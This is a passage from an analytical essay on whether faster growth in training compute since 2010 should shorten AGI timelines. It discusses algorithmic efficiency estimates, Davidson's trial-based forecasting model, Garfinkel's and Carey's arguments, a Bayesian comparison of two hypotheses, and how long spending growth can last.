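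Much of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a low level of performance, and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. If this trend is extrapolated to the compute used in 2023, the switch to early transformers multiplied efficiency by 352. A better division of compute between bigger models and more data, which developers adopted after 2022, added a factor of 3.7, and everything else added a factor of 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. This is a bold extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, at least five orders of magnitude short of the frontier.

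In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public methods and text datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better methods by a factor of 3.7. Combined, they reduced it by only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, rather than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two factors. Patel and Han suspect that many improvements in method help only in larger models, often by keeping long training runs from breaking down.

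Some of the apparent efficiency gain from better data comes from concentrating training on what benchmarks measure. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Llama 2, which was trained mostly on random web pages, with Qwen3, which was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't include such questions.

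| Source | What became more efficient | Gain per year | OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small language models, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 0.20 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition at AlexNet's level, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 0.23 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models at frontier scale, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 0.32 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition, in the decade to 2022 | 2.5-fold | 0.40 |
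| Epoch AI | All training of recent models, best guess | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 1.0 (0.3 to 1.7) |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against taking comfort when several of these numbers agree. It uses three well-known estimates that compute needs halve every 8, 6 and 7½ months. These are close, but two are for the compute needed to train a model and the third is for the compute needed to run one.

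None of the estimates covers the years before 2012, but an explanation based on steady efficiency growth depends on what happened then. The nearest evidence is Grace's 2013 survey of chess, Go and several kinds of mathematical and scientific software. As Hernandez and Brown summarise it, better algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. With hardware improving by 0.15 OOM a year, efficiency grew by 0.08 to 0.15 OOM a year. If machine learning was similar, and its rate then rose to between 0.23 and 0.45 OOM a year after 2012, efficiency growth sped up along with compute. Capability should then have accelerated 2.7- to 4.3-fold, which makes the lack of a matching change harder to explain. However, some older software improved faster. On one benchmark, programs for mixed-integer optimisation, which is used in scheduling and planning, doubled in speed every 13 months for two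 decades, or 0.28 OOM a year.

Another difficulty for this explanation is that efficiency gains can depend on scale. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' examples, a series of transformers gains 63% a year in efficiency over an LSTM while compute grows 4.1-fold a year. The advantage grows with the size of the training run, roughly as compute to the power 0.35, without any new invention during the series. Had compute grown at its pre-2010 rate, the same transformers would have gained only about 15% a year. Measured against an ordinary transformer, their gain is zero at either rate. So efficiency growth is partly a result of compute growth, and we can't assume it stayed constant while compute growth more than tripled. To the extent that efficiency gains come from scale, the expected speed-up moves back towards 3.7 times.

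The model can also be applied to the reverse case in 2024, when the ECI began to rise 1.85 times as fast but training compute did not speed up. If compute grew by 0.70 OOM a year throughout and efficiency had been growing by 0.5 OOM a year, efficiency growth would have had to rise to about 1.5 OOM, or 33-fold, a year. That rate is near the top of Epoch AI's range.

Retraining the best speech and vision methods of 1995, 2000, 2005 and 2010 at several sizes on modern hardware would settle much of this question, because it would show how much compute each needs to reach the same result. If efficiency was already growing by 0.5 OOM a year before 2010, the expected acceleration was modest and could easily have gone unnoticed.

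### Delay and thresholds

Training compute began growing faster in 2010 but did not suddenly jump to a higher level, so the effect of the break on compute built up over years. If useful abilities need far more compute than anyone had in 2010, the effect on capabilities could appear many years after the break.

Suppose an ability appears only above 10²³ FLOP. The fitted trend for training compute starts at about 10¹⁵ FLOP in 2010, so the ability is eight orders of magnitude away. At the old growth rate that takes 47 years, and at the new one less than 13. The ability would arrive in about 2022 instead of 2057, a huge effect of the 2010 break, but nobody looking for a break in 2010 would see it. (The largest projects were ahead of the trend, and GPT-3 passed 10²³ FLOP in 2020.)

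The history of neural networks fits this account quite well. In 1960 Frank Rosenblatt, who built some of the first, recognised that larger ones would need more computing power than the computers of the day could provide. According to Thompson and colleagues, much of the academic work stopped for lack of computing power, and in 2009 deep networks were still too slow for large applications. GPUs made them 5 to 15 times faster at first, and more than 35 times faster by 2012. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* treats this as a general pattern in which simple methods start to give impressive results once compute is cheap enough. Different tasks would cross their compute thresholds at different dates, as speech, images and Go seem to have done.

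Researchers disagree about how sharp such thresholds are. Some have reported "emergent" abilities that suddenly appear in models above a certain size, and others argue that most of these are a mirage. Sudden jumps are unsurprising on all-or-nothing tasks. If a formula generates a sequence of numbers, a model that has learned most of the formula will still get the next number wrong. Epoch AI expects performance on most economically important work to improve more gradually, and cites evidence that average scores across broad collections of tasks rise smoothly with scale. Thresholds can therefore explain why a particular ability arrived late, but a broad index would bend sharply only if many abilities crossed their thresholds at about the same time.

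If delay explains the gap, progress should depend on effective compute rather than the date. A developer who reaches a given level of it two years after its rivals should gain the new abilities two years after them, and small models should still lack those abilities even with today's best methods. If returns are falling instead, each tenfold increase in effective compute should bring a smaller gain than the last, with no later burst to make up for it.

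### The largest run and everyone else

The training compute series tracks milestone systems, which use far more compute than most researchers ever get. As a rough illustration, suppose a typical researcher's budget stays the same, so their compute grows only as fast as hardware gets cheaper, by 0.15 OOM a year, while milestone compute grows by 0.63 OOM a year. After ten years, the gap between them has widened by a factor of about 60,000. Progress on a benchmark where academics with ordinary budgets set the records could then continue at its old pace, even if returns to compute were constant.

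The computing power of whole economies did not break in the way milestone compute did. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, estimate the total stock in the United States from official figures on investment, prices and depreciation. It grew mainly because hardware got cheaper, doubling about every two years. They combine it with the number of people in relevant jobs:

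output = *A* × (computing stock)^0.2 × (researchers)^0.8.

*A* is productivity. The exponents come from the accounts of research organisations, which pay staff about 80% of their value added. In this model, doubling the computing stock raises output by only 15%. This helps explain why the number of AI papers and patents doubled about every ten years over the long run.

But the model assumes that AI gets a fixed share of all computing, and that share almost certainly rose. Nvidia's revenue equaled 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. If AI researchers' compute went from doubling every 20 months to doubling every six, then with a weight of 0.2 this adds about 0.28 doublings of output a year to the earlier 0.1, so output should double about every two and a half years. Patents have grown about that fast since 2012, and so has Douglas and Verstyuk's index of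 thousands of machine learning benchmarks, but papers have not. The index begins only in 2009 and rises when researchers introduce new benchmarks as well as when scores improve, so we can't use it to tell whether the pace changed in 2010. Patents have a longer record and suggest a break, though companies may also have filed more of them because AI had become commercially valuable.

Unequal access to compute also affects how much people gain from better methods. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress since 2012 may have made training only about 20 times more efficient for someone using 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with thousands of times at the frontier. Ordinary researchers might even struggle to discover the best methods, because those methods can look unremarkable in small experiments.

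To test this explanation, one could sort benchmark records by the compute used to set them. If unequal access is hiding the break, the records set by large projects should accelerate and the rest should not. Unequal access can't explain why progress didn't accelerate in any field where the largest projects already hold the records.

### Is there a good scale for capability?

All these explanations assume the capability measure is accurate, but benchmarks saturate, and they now do so faster. According to Hernandez and Brown, programs took 15 years to match people on the handwritten digits of MNIST, seven years on ImageNet, and nine months on GLUE, a set of language tasks.

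The choice of scale also matters, as it did for AlexNet, because steady progress on one scale can be an acceleration or a slowdown on another. We can't tell from the scores alone which scale is right, because every scale that gives better systems higher scores ranks them in the same order.

Nobody has found a unit for general capability that works like a degree of temperature, which is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability is proportional to time horizon, that one update was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On a log scale it was 1.3 doublings, which sounds much more reasonable, but if we choose the scale for that reason, we are relying on our intuition about how much capability grew instead of measuring it.

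The ECI has the same problem, because its units depend on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve as ability rises, only shifted or stretched. Other curves can fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. This matters for the 2024 break, when developers released the first reasoning models and researchers introduced many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If the new tests separate models more finely than the old ones did, or favour what reasoning models are good at, the same real progress could produce a steeper line. METR's measure might have a similar problem, because its short tasks and most of its long ones come from different collections. The two measures may therefore share a distortion, which would make their agreement weaker evidence of a real acceleration.

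I̶t would be going too far to conclude that nothing can be measured.

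## Does a break in inputs alone justify expecting AGI sooner?

A forecaster who distrusts every capability measure can still try to forecast from the inputs. Davidson's 2021 model of AGI timelines was designed for roughly this situation. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has heard only three things each year since: how many people work on AI, how much compute they use, and whether anyone has built AGI. The model estimates how likely this person should think it is that AGI will arrive by 2036.

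Faster growth in compute is a good reason to expect AGI sooner if you know nothing else. But most people who argue about timelines also know something about what AI systems can do, and for them faster growth in compute can be a reason to expect it later.

### The chance of success after many failures

The model treats AI research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. A forecaster has to make four choices. The first-trial probability, 1/*X*, is the chance of success on the first trial, judged before anyone has tried. The number of virtual successes, *v*, controls how quickly failures lower the estimated chance of success, which falls faster when *v* is smaller. The regime start-time determines which failures count. The trial definition sets what counts as one trial, such as a calendar year or a certain increase in compute.

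After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1/(*X* + *n*/*v*).

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and fifty trials fail. The probability of success on the next trial falls to 1/600 if *v* is 0.1, to 1/150 if *v* is 1, and only to 1/105 if *v* is 10. Davidson considers the update much too large when *v* is 0.1 and much too small when *v* is 10, and mostly uses *v* = 1.

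With *v* = 1, the next trial fails with probability (*X* + *n* − 1)/(*X* + *n*), the one after it with probability (*X* + *n*)/(*X* + *n* + 1), and so on. When we multiply *m* of these fractions together, each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. The chance that all *m* trials fail is therefore (*X* + *n* − 1)/(*X* + *n* + *m* − 1), and the chance that at least one succeeds is

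*m*/(*X* + *n* + *m* − 1) ≈ *m*/(*X* + *n* + *m*) when *X* is large.

Davidson treats each calendar year as a trial and uses 300 as the central value for *X*. By 2020, 64 trials had failed since 1956, and 16 more remained until 2036. This gives a chance of AGI by 2036 of 16/(300 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%.

That number is low mostly because of *X*. Without any failures it would have been 16/316, or 5.1%, so 64 years without AGI lowered it by less than one percentage point.

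To choose *X*, Davidson looked at how long other ambitious projects took. For eleven major goals that scientific fields pursued and reached, the median time was 75 years. Because that list leaves out failures, Davidson cautiously assumed a 25% chance of success in the first hundred years, which makes *X* about 300. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and favours values of *X* from 100 to 1,000, which give a 1.5% to 9% chance of AGI by 2036. Epoch AI considers the choice of comparison projects and the adjustments for other kinds of trial to be the most important part of the model.

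A commenter on Epoch AI's explanation of the model objected that it makes no sense to talk about a "first trial", let alone use its probability to predict later ones. The objection is fair if the trials are taken literally, since nobody was going to build AGI in 1956. Davidson replies to similar complaints that the trials are only a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort AGI might require, and that other reasonable ways would change the answer by less than a factor of two. In one alternative, AGI requires several independent advances, so early success is very unlikely. If the chance of success in the first century stays the same, this version gives 5.4% for 2036 with two advances and 6.9% with a hundred. These forecasts are higher than the simple model's because they shift probability from the first few decades to later ones.

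### Counting compute instead of years

If compute drives progress, a year in which it grows fourfold should count for more than a year in which it grows by half. Davidson therefore tries another definition of a trial, the "compute trial", which is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system. It uses percentages because nobody knows how much compute AGI will require, even to within several orders of magnitude. Under this definition, going from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP counts as much as going from 10²² to 10²³.

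Each doubling of compute contains about 70 compute trials (ln 2/ln 1.01). Before 2010, compute doubled every 21.3 months, which gives about 39 trials a year. The later doubling time of 5.7 months gives about 147 a year.

Changing the definition of a trial requires changing *X*. Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success however small the trial is, so it implies a 91% chance of AGI within the first ten years if each trial is a year, but 99% if each trial is a month. Davidson avoids this problem by choosing *X* and the trial definition together.

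To isolate the effect of the 2010 break, suppose that a first-year chance of 1 in 300 was right for a field whose compute grew at the old pace. At that pace, each year had 39 compute trials, so *X* becomes 300 × 39, or 11,700. The table shows the formula's results for this value and for a more optimistic one of 50 × 39, or 1,950, assuming that growth keeps its post-2010 pace until 2036.

| Case | Failures by 2020 | Trials from 2020 to 2036 | Chance by 2036, *X* = 11,700 | Chance by 2036, *X* = 1,950 |
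|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break in compute | 2,496 | 624 | 4.2% | 12% |
| Break in 2010 | 3,576 | 2,352 | 13% | 30% |
| Break in 2010, earlier failures ignored | 1,470 | 2,352 | 15% | 41% |

With no break, the first answer is 4.2%, the same as with calendar years. The break raises it to 13%. This is slightly less than the growth in trials would suggest, because faster growth also produced 1,080 extra failures between 2010 and 2020. Those failures lower the estimate by about one percentage point when *X* is 11,700 and five when it is 1,950. The reduction is larger for the smaller *X* because someone that optimistic had more reason to expect one of those trials to succeed.

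The last row also moves the regime start-time to 2010, which adds only two points for someone who thought AGI was hard to begin with. This move also risks double counting, because compute trials already give the slow years before 2010 less weight. To exclude those years entirely, a forecaster would need a reason other than the change in growth, such as a belief that AGI was impossible with the computers of the time.

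Davidson considers such reasons. One late start-time is 2000, about when a billion dollars could first buy computers as powerful as a human brain, by one estimate of the brain's computing power. With a high first-trial probability and aggressive input forecasts, a late start raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 15% to 25% if trials are measured by researchers' work, and from 22% to 28% if they are measured by compute.

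### Davidson's forecasts and what has happened since

Davidson's compute forecasts for 2036 start from GPT-3 (about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and $4.6 million) and assume that computation becomes a hundred times cheaper by then, rather than simply extending the post-2010 growth rate. In the conservative case, the largest training run costs $100 million in 2036, so compute grows by 3.3 orders of magnitude. In the aggressive case, it costs $100 billion, and compute grows by 6.3.

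Davidson used four methods to turn this growth into a probability. One compares compute with research. Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold gain in image-recognition efficiency over seven years, or about 5.5 doublings, while the total amount of AI research ever done roughly doubled. One doubling of research therefore seemed equivalent to about five doublings of compute. The other three methods use estimates of the computation in biological brains. A brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ over thirty years of life, while all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history may have performed about 10⁴¹.

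| Method | Counting starts at | Chance by 2036, $100 million run | Chance by 2036, $100 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compared with compute | $1 of compute in 1956 | 7% | 13% |
| Even chance of AGI by 10²⁴ FLOP | $1 of compute in 1956 | 8.9% | 16% |
| Even chance of AGI by 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | 13% | 22% |
| Equal chance for each OOM from 10²¹ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, with 20% left for more | 10²¹ FLOP | 15% | 29% |

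The starting point of 10²¹ FLOP would run a brain for about two weeks, which Davidson treats as the minimum developers would need to test an AGI. GPT-3 used only 300 times that much compute, so the methods that start there count very few failures. They also give the highest probabilities, although the last one differs in its formula as well as its starting point.

Averaging the four methods, with equal weight on the two spending cases, gives 15%. Davidson's central estimates for 2036 were therefore 4% based on calendar years, 8% based on the amount of research and 15% based on compute. After setting aside some probability for AGI being impossible, Davidson estimated 8% overall, with a range of 1% to 18%.

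Those numbers are now mainly of historical interest. By July 2025, Grok 4 had used 3.2 OOM more compute than GPT-3, nearly all the growth that the conservative case allowed by 2036. Davidson also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the overall estimate for 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. Part of this drop reflects the five years that would have passed.

The failures themselves are weak evidence against AGI in this model. In 2020, under the method that gives an even chance of AGI by 10⁴¹ FLOP, the next tenfold increase in training compute had a 4.3% chance of producing AGI. After compute grew more than a thousandfold without producing AGI, up to and including Grok 4, the chance for the next tenfold increase is 3.7%.

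### The model cannot register a mismatch

Davidson's imagined forecaster, living in isolation, is not told that speech recognition improved much faster after 2012 or that chess did not. The model counts each compute trial equally, however much or little developers gained from it. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about capabilities to produce a starting point that forecasters could then adjust. Without that evidence, the model is a poor way to tell whether the break in inputs mattered.

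Its justification for compute trials contains a hidden assumption about returns. The model of research behind them is

d*A*/d*t* = δ · (d*C*/d*t*) · *A*^φ,

where *A* is the level of AI technology, *C* is the largest amount of compute used so far, δ is a constant, and φ measures how much earlier progress helps or hinders later progress. If φ is less than 1, the solution has *A* growing in proportion to *C* to the power 1/(1 − φ). With φ at 0.5, for instance, every 1% increase in compute raises the level of technology by about 2%, in 1970 and in 2020 alike. Davidson then assumes that each 1% increase in *A* has the same chance of producing AGI.

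Suppose returns to compute fell after 2010, so that each increase produced less progress than before and technology kept advancing at its old pace. The right answer would then be 4.2%, the one with no break, even though compute did grow faster. If returns held up, the answer would be 13%. The whole effect of the break on the forecast therefore depends on returns to compute, which the model doesn't observe.

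Steady algorithmic progress would also shrink the effect. If algorithmic efficiency grew by 0.5 OOM a year before and after 2010, effective compute grew only 1.7 times as fast after the break as before it. Counting trials in effective compute, with *X* again set to match the old pace, gives 6.8% for 2036. So even with constant returns, the break might add less than three percentage points.

### If compute grew faster, it bought less

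Garfinkel (2018), in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, pointed out that the compute figures OpenAI published that year could just as easily be evidence against near-term AGI as evidence for it. Many people had taken the figures as a sign that AGI was near, and Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, used the trend to argue that near-term AGI was plausible.

Garfinkel argued that because people had already seen how much AI was improving, learning that compute had grown faster than they thought would mean they had overestimated how much progress each increase in compute produced. They must also have overestimated how long the growth could last, since faster growth reaches its limits sooner. Here Garfinkel relied on Ryan Carey, who had argued that costs would stop the trend within the decade. Progress should then slow fairly soon, and at a lower level of capability than people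 had expected.

In the capability model from the last section, *b* is the return to compute. Suppose an observer has measured the pace of progress correctly but thinks compute is growing by 0.17 OOM a year, when it is really growing by 0.63. If efficiency is constant, the correct *b* is only 27% of what the observer believed. Correcting the error doesn't change the forecast as long as compute keeps growing at 0.63 OOM a year, because the observed pace continues. But if compute growth falls back to 0.17, progress falls to 27% of its present pace, which the observer would not have foreseen. If efficiency is also growing by 0.5 OOM a year, progress falls to 59% of its present pace.

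Garfinkel calls this pessimistic reading "something like the default one", because it is how people react in other fields. Drug companies have spent exponentially more on research and their tools have steadily improved, yet they develop new drugs at about the same rate. They call this Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards) and treat it as a problem. Nobody takes their growing research budgets as a sign that medicine is about to be transformed. AI may be different, but anyone who thinks so has to explain why.

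This seems right, though incomplete, and it shows that Garfinkel and Davidson disagree less than they appear to, because they are advising people who know different things. Davidson's forecaster has seen the inputs but none of the results, so more input means more chances of success. Garfinkel's reader has watched the results for years and is only now learning how much input they took. Learning that they took a lot should make that reader less optimistic about what further input will achieve.

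The pessimistic reading has been a poor forecast, though. Garfinkel expected a slowdown fairly soon, barring major changes. Eight years later, frontier training compute is still growing about fivefold a year, and most general measures of capability rose faster after 2024 than before. But the point about returns doesn't depend on when the growth ends, and it still holds for anyone who measured past progress correctly.

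### Was past progress measured correctly?

*On AI and Compute* (2019), a forum post, questions that condition. It starts from a simple equation:

capability = compute × algorithms.

If compute turns out to be higher than people thought, their estimate of algorithms, capability, or both has to change. Garfinkel holds capability fixed and concludes that algorithms must be worse than they seemed. The post's author had at first held algorithms fixed and concluded that AI systems must be more capable than they looked. Which estimate should change depends on how well we can observe capability. The author grants that lowering the estimate of algorithms is probably the right default, but thinks there is some case for raising the estimate of capability too.

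How much room? Take logarithms, so that the product becomes a sum, and suppose the errors in the two estimates are independent and roughly bell-shaped. Let *s*ₖ be the typical error in the estimate of capability and *s*ₐ the typical error in the estimate of algorithms. The share of the surprise that should go to capability is then

*s*ₖ²/(*s*ₖ² + *s*ₐ²).

If compute turns out to be 2 OOM higher than expected, and our estimates of capability and algorithms are equally uncertain, we should raise the capability estimate by 1 OOM and lower the algorithms estimate by 1 OOM. If the error in the capability estimate is half as large as the error in the algorithms estimate, we should raise capability by only 0.4 OOM and lower algorithms by 1.6 OOM. The reply is therefore fully correct only if we know almost nothing about what AI systems can do but a good deal about the quality of their algorithms,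 which would be strange.

In the comments under *On AI and Compute*, one commenter asks whether Garfinkel would be right if we had a measure of when AI has reached human level, such as solving a set of Atari video games with very little practice. The author says yes, provided that people already knew where AI stood on that measure, and how fast it was advancing, before they saw the compute figures. But the author doubts that anyone has such a measure, and admits to having little more to go on than a sense that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, was more impressive than AlphaStar.

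The commenter thinks researchers can do better than this. When a program called Go-Explore achieved a very high score on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, many researchers were unimpressed because they considered the assumptions built into its method as well as the score. The commenter adds that people who extrapolate from such judgements should move their forecasts later if they had not known how fast compute was growing.

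Another exchange is about the post's estimate that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, had about as much computing power as a blackbird's brain. The author finds this hopeful, since systems with human-sized computing power should be far more impressive. A commenter instead concludes that AlphaZero's algorithms must be poor, because a blackbird finds food and avoids cats in the real world without millions of practice games. Both readings are reasonable because the two sides have no agreed way to judge how capable a blackbird is.

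We now have better measures of capability than people had in 2019, but they start too late to cover the years around 2010. Our estimate of capability for those years is therefore more open to revision than our estimate for the present.

### Does it matter if compute crosses a threshold?

Another way to defend the optimistic reading is to argue that past returns are irrelevant. If AGI becomes possible once developers have about as much compute as a human brain, faster growth in compute makes it possible sooner.

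Garfinkel anticipated this reply in a note and set three conditions for it. Its supporters must first estimate the necessary compute from evidence independent of current returns. They must then show that developers will reach that amount before growth hits a limit. Finally, they must show that this much compute is nearly sufficient, so that systems able to do much of what people do would follow quickly. Garfinkel thinks it is very hard to make a convincing case for all three.

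Garfinkel thinks that even a successful argument would have a limited effect. It might lead someone who already believed in the threshold to expect it in five years instead of ten, but it gives doubters no new reason to believe in it. If you give the whole argument a one in ten chance of being correct, moving the threshold from ten years away to five can add at most ten percentage points to the chance of AGI within five years, and almost nothing to the chance within twenty.

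*On AI and Compute* tries to meet the first condition with estimates of the brain's computing power that run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. That is a range of four OOM, which takes more than six years to cross at the post-2010 pace and about 24 years at the old one. The post settles on 10¹⁶ and derives two milestones. Eighteen years of a human brain, enough to raise an adult, comes to roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. Three hundred years comes to about 10²⁶. (The second figure allows for slow learning: a person would need about 300 years to play as many games of Go as AlphaGo Zero played in training.)

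The post said a project should reach the first milestone within five years, even if growth slowed. GPT-4 reached it after four, with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Grok 4 passed the second milestone in 2025. So developers met the second of Garfinkel's conditions for these two milestones. Neither model was AGI, which counts against the third condition. The post had allowed for this, predicting that the field would have to wait for better algorithms once the compute was available. But if that wait could be long, we can infer little from faster growth in compute about when it will end.

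Still, the threshold argument has some merit. Within about three years of GPT-4, AI systems could do software tasks that take people many hours. Someone who had expected a great deal from human-sized compute would have been closer to the truth than someone who had expected little.

A forecaster can also assume a threshold without knowing where it is. Davidson's fourth method gives each OOM between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP an equal 4% chance of being the one that produces AGI. Before accounting for any failures, growth of 0.17 OOM a year gives a 0.7% chance of AGI per year, and growth of 0.63 OOM a year gives 2.5%. Under this method, the break in inputs brings AGI modestly closer, whatever the past returns to compute. The method still requires Garfinkel's third condition, because it assumes that developers will know how to use the compute when they have it.

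### Weighing the break with Bayes' rule

There are two rival hypotheses about the 2010 break. Under the "new regime" hypothesis, each increase in compute contributed as much to progress as before, so faster compute growth produced faster progress. Under the "falling returns" hypothesis, developers used more compute but gained less from each increase, so progress kept roughly its old pace. We can update between them with Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds by the ratio of how probable our later observations were under each hypothesis.

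Both the new-regime hypothesis and the falling-returns hypothesis lead us to expect a break in inputs, since both involve a surge in spending. If we give the two hypotheses even odds, and put the chance of a break at 0.9 under a new regime and 0.8 under falling returns, then seeing the break raises the probability of a new regime from 50% to 53%. The 0.9 and 0.8 are illustrative, but we see little reason for them to be far apart. So even a more than threefold rise in the growth rate of compute is only weak evidence for a new regime.

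Capabilities are much more informative, provided we can measure them. Suppose the available measures would show a capability break with probability 0.7 under a new regime and 0.2 under falling returns. (The second probability is above zero because methods might have improved at about the same time for other reasons.) If a break appears, the odds become 0.9 × 0.7 to 0.8 × 0.2, and the probability of a new regime rises to about 80%. If none appears, the odds become 0.9 × 0.3 to 0.8 × 0.8, and the probability falls to about 30%.

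Now suppose the capability measures are so poor that they would show a break with probability only 0.2 under a new regime and 0.1 under falling returns. If they show no break, the odds of a new regime against falling returns are 0.9 × 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.9, which is even. Not finding a capability break only cancels the slight evidence for a new regime that the input break provided.

The last column of the table converts these probabilities into forecasts for 2036, as seen from 2020. Each forecast is an average of 13% for a new regime and 4.2% for falling returns, weighted by the probability of each case.

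| What we observe | Odds, new regime to falling returns | Probability of new regime | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input break only | 0.90 to 0.80 | 53% | 9% |
| Input break and capability break | 0.63 to 0.16 | 80% | 11% |
| Input break, no capability break, good measures | 0.27 to 0.64 | 30% | 7% |
| Input break, no capability break, poor measures | 0.72 to 0.72 | 50% | 9% |

An input break alone therefore raises the forecast from 4.2% to about 9%, though it gives no evidence about which hypothesis is right. The forecast rises this much because we started with even odds that compute kept its value, in which case a large increase in compute makes AGI more likely to arrive sooner. Someone who started out 90% sure of falling returns would get only about 5%.

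For AI as a whole, the last row probably fits the record around 2010, given how poor the measures for those years are. Speech and image recognition did speed up soon after 2010, which favours a new regime. If we treat this as a capability break detected despite poor measures, the probability of a new regime rises to 69%. The two fields are not separate pieces of evidence, though, because both sped up when researchers switched to deep learning.

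(The acceleration of 2024 doesn't fit into this calculation, because neither hypothesis about 2010 predicts a capability break without an input break.)

All the forecasts in the table also assume that compute keeps growing at its post-2010 pace until 2036. If growth slows under the new-regime hypothesis, there would be fewer trials by 2036 than the 13% forecast assumes. The assumption matters even more under falling returns, because in that case only rapid growth in spending has kept progress at its old pace, and without it the chance of AGI by 2036 would be below 4.2%.

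## How long can the growth in inputs last?

Compute can keep growing at its post-2010 pace until 2036 only if somebody keeps paying for it, since most of the growth comes from bigger budgets. Spending that grows faster than the economy takes up a larger share of it every year, so at some point it has to slow down. If *s* is the share of the economy that goes to the largest training run, and *s*ₘₐₓ is the largest share anyone would pay, then

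years left = log₁₀(*s*ₘₐₓ ÷ *s*) ÷ (growth of spending − growth of the economy),

with both growth rates in OOM a year.

Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train, or 0.0015% of American GDP. If nobody would ever spend more than 1% of GDP on one training run, the ceiling is about $330 billion, 2.8 OOM more than Grok 4 cost. Training costs have been growing by 0.54 OOM a year and the economy grows by about 0.02 OOM a year, so the largest run would reach the ceiling 5.4 years after Grok 4, around the end of 2030.

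The date when spending growth ends depends more on the growth rate than on the ceiling. Raising the ceiling to 10% of GDP postpones that date by less than two years, while halving the growth of spending postpones it by about six. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about the ceiling and still get a reasonable date, but needs a good estimate of the growth rate.

### Carey's ten-million-dollar project

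Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, applied this argument to the trend that OpenAI had just published. If compute doubles every 3.5 months, it grows tenfold in slightly less than a year. Over the long run computation had become ten times cheaper every four years, but recently that had taken about twelve. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest project was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (The sum contains a slip, because it subtracts the price improvement from the years per tenfold increase instead of from the growth rate. The correct range is 1.05 to 1.28 years, which brings the end forward by a few months.)

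Carey started with AlphaGo Zero and made a rough guess that it had cost about $10 million, including experiments. DeepMind had used hardware worth up to $35 million, but shared it with other projects. At Google's public rental prices, the final run alone would have cost $35 million, and Carey assumed Google's internal cost was about a tenth of that.

Carey set the ceiling at $20 billion for a company, roughly what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development in a year. He set it at $200 billion for the American government, or 1% of GDP at the time. The Manhattan Project took about that share of GDP at its peak, and NASA took about half as much during the Apollo programme.

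At Carey's rates, spending would take 3.7 to 4.6 years to grow from $10 million to $20 billion, an increase of 3.3 orders of magnitude, and 4.9 to 6.0 years to reach $200 billion. Specialised chips that made computation another thousand times cheaper would add three or four years. Carey therefore expected the trend to last at most 3.5 to 10 years, ending between early 2022 and mid-2028. For the trend to continue much longer, the economy would have to grow at least tenfold a year, and Carey could imagine only extremely powerful AI causing that.

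Greg Brockman of OpenAI had recently told a House of Representatives committee that the trend would continue for five years with existing hardware technology. By Carey's figures, private companies would have dropped out by then, and the government could have continued for about another year.

### Lohn and Musser's three constraints

Lohn and Musser (2022) returned to the question in *AI and Compute*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that shares its title with OpenAI's post. They gave three reasons to expect a slowdown: training was expensive, chips were scarce, and very large models were hard to spread over many processors.

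They measured compute in petaFLOPS-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and found that a petaFLOPS-day cost about $450 on chips rented from Google. OpenAI's trend implied that the largest model at the end of 2021 would use just over a million petaFLOPS-days, costing more than $450 million. By October 2024 the largest model would cost a larger share of American GDP than a year of the Apollo programme did, and by June 2026 it would cost more than the entire GDP. Doubling the compute available for a dollar every two years would delay this only until May 2027.

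Estimates of chip supply gave a similar date. Lohn and Musser estimated that 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year, probably an overestimate, and that each chip lasted three years. By the end of 2025, a single model that followed the trend would need all of those chips for three years. A tenfold error in the supply estimate would move this date by only a year.

The third constraint was communication between chips. The largest models no longer fitted on one chip, so developers had to split them across several. Megatron-Turing, a language model from 2021, used 4,480 GPUs, with each copy of the model spread over 280 of them. The chips have to pass their results to one another, and at a large enough scale this takes up much of the training time. Lohn and Musser thought this was arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and some experts doubted that developers could split up models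 like GPT-3 much further.

They expected the trend to break within two to three years at the latest, and suspected that it already had. GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied for its release date. The trillion-parameter model Nvidia was planning would have been about a year behind the trend.

### How the forecasts turned out

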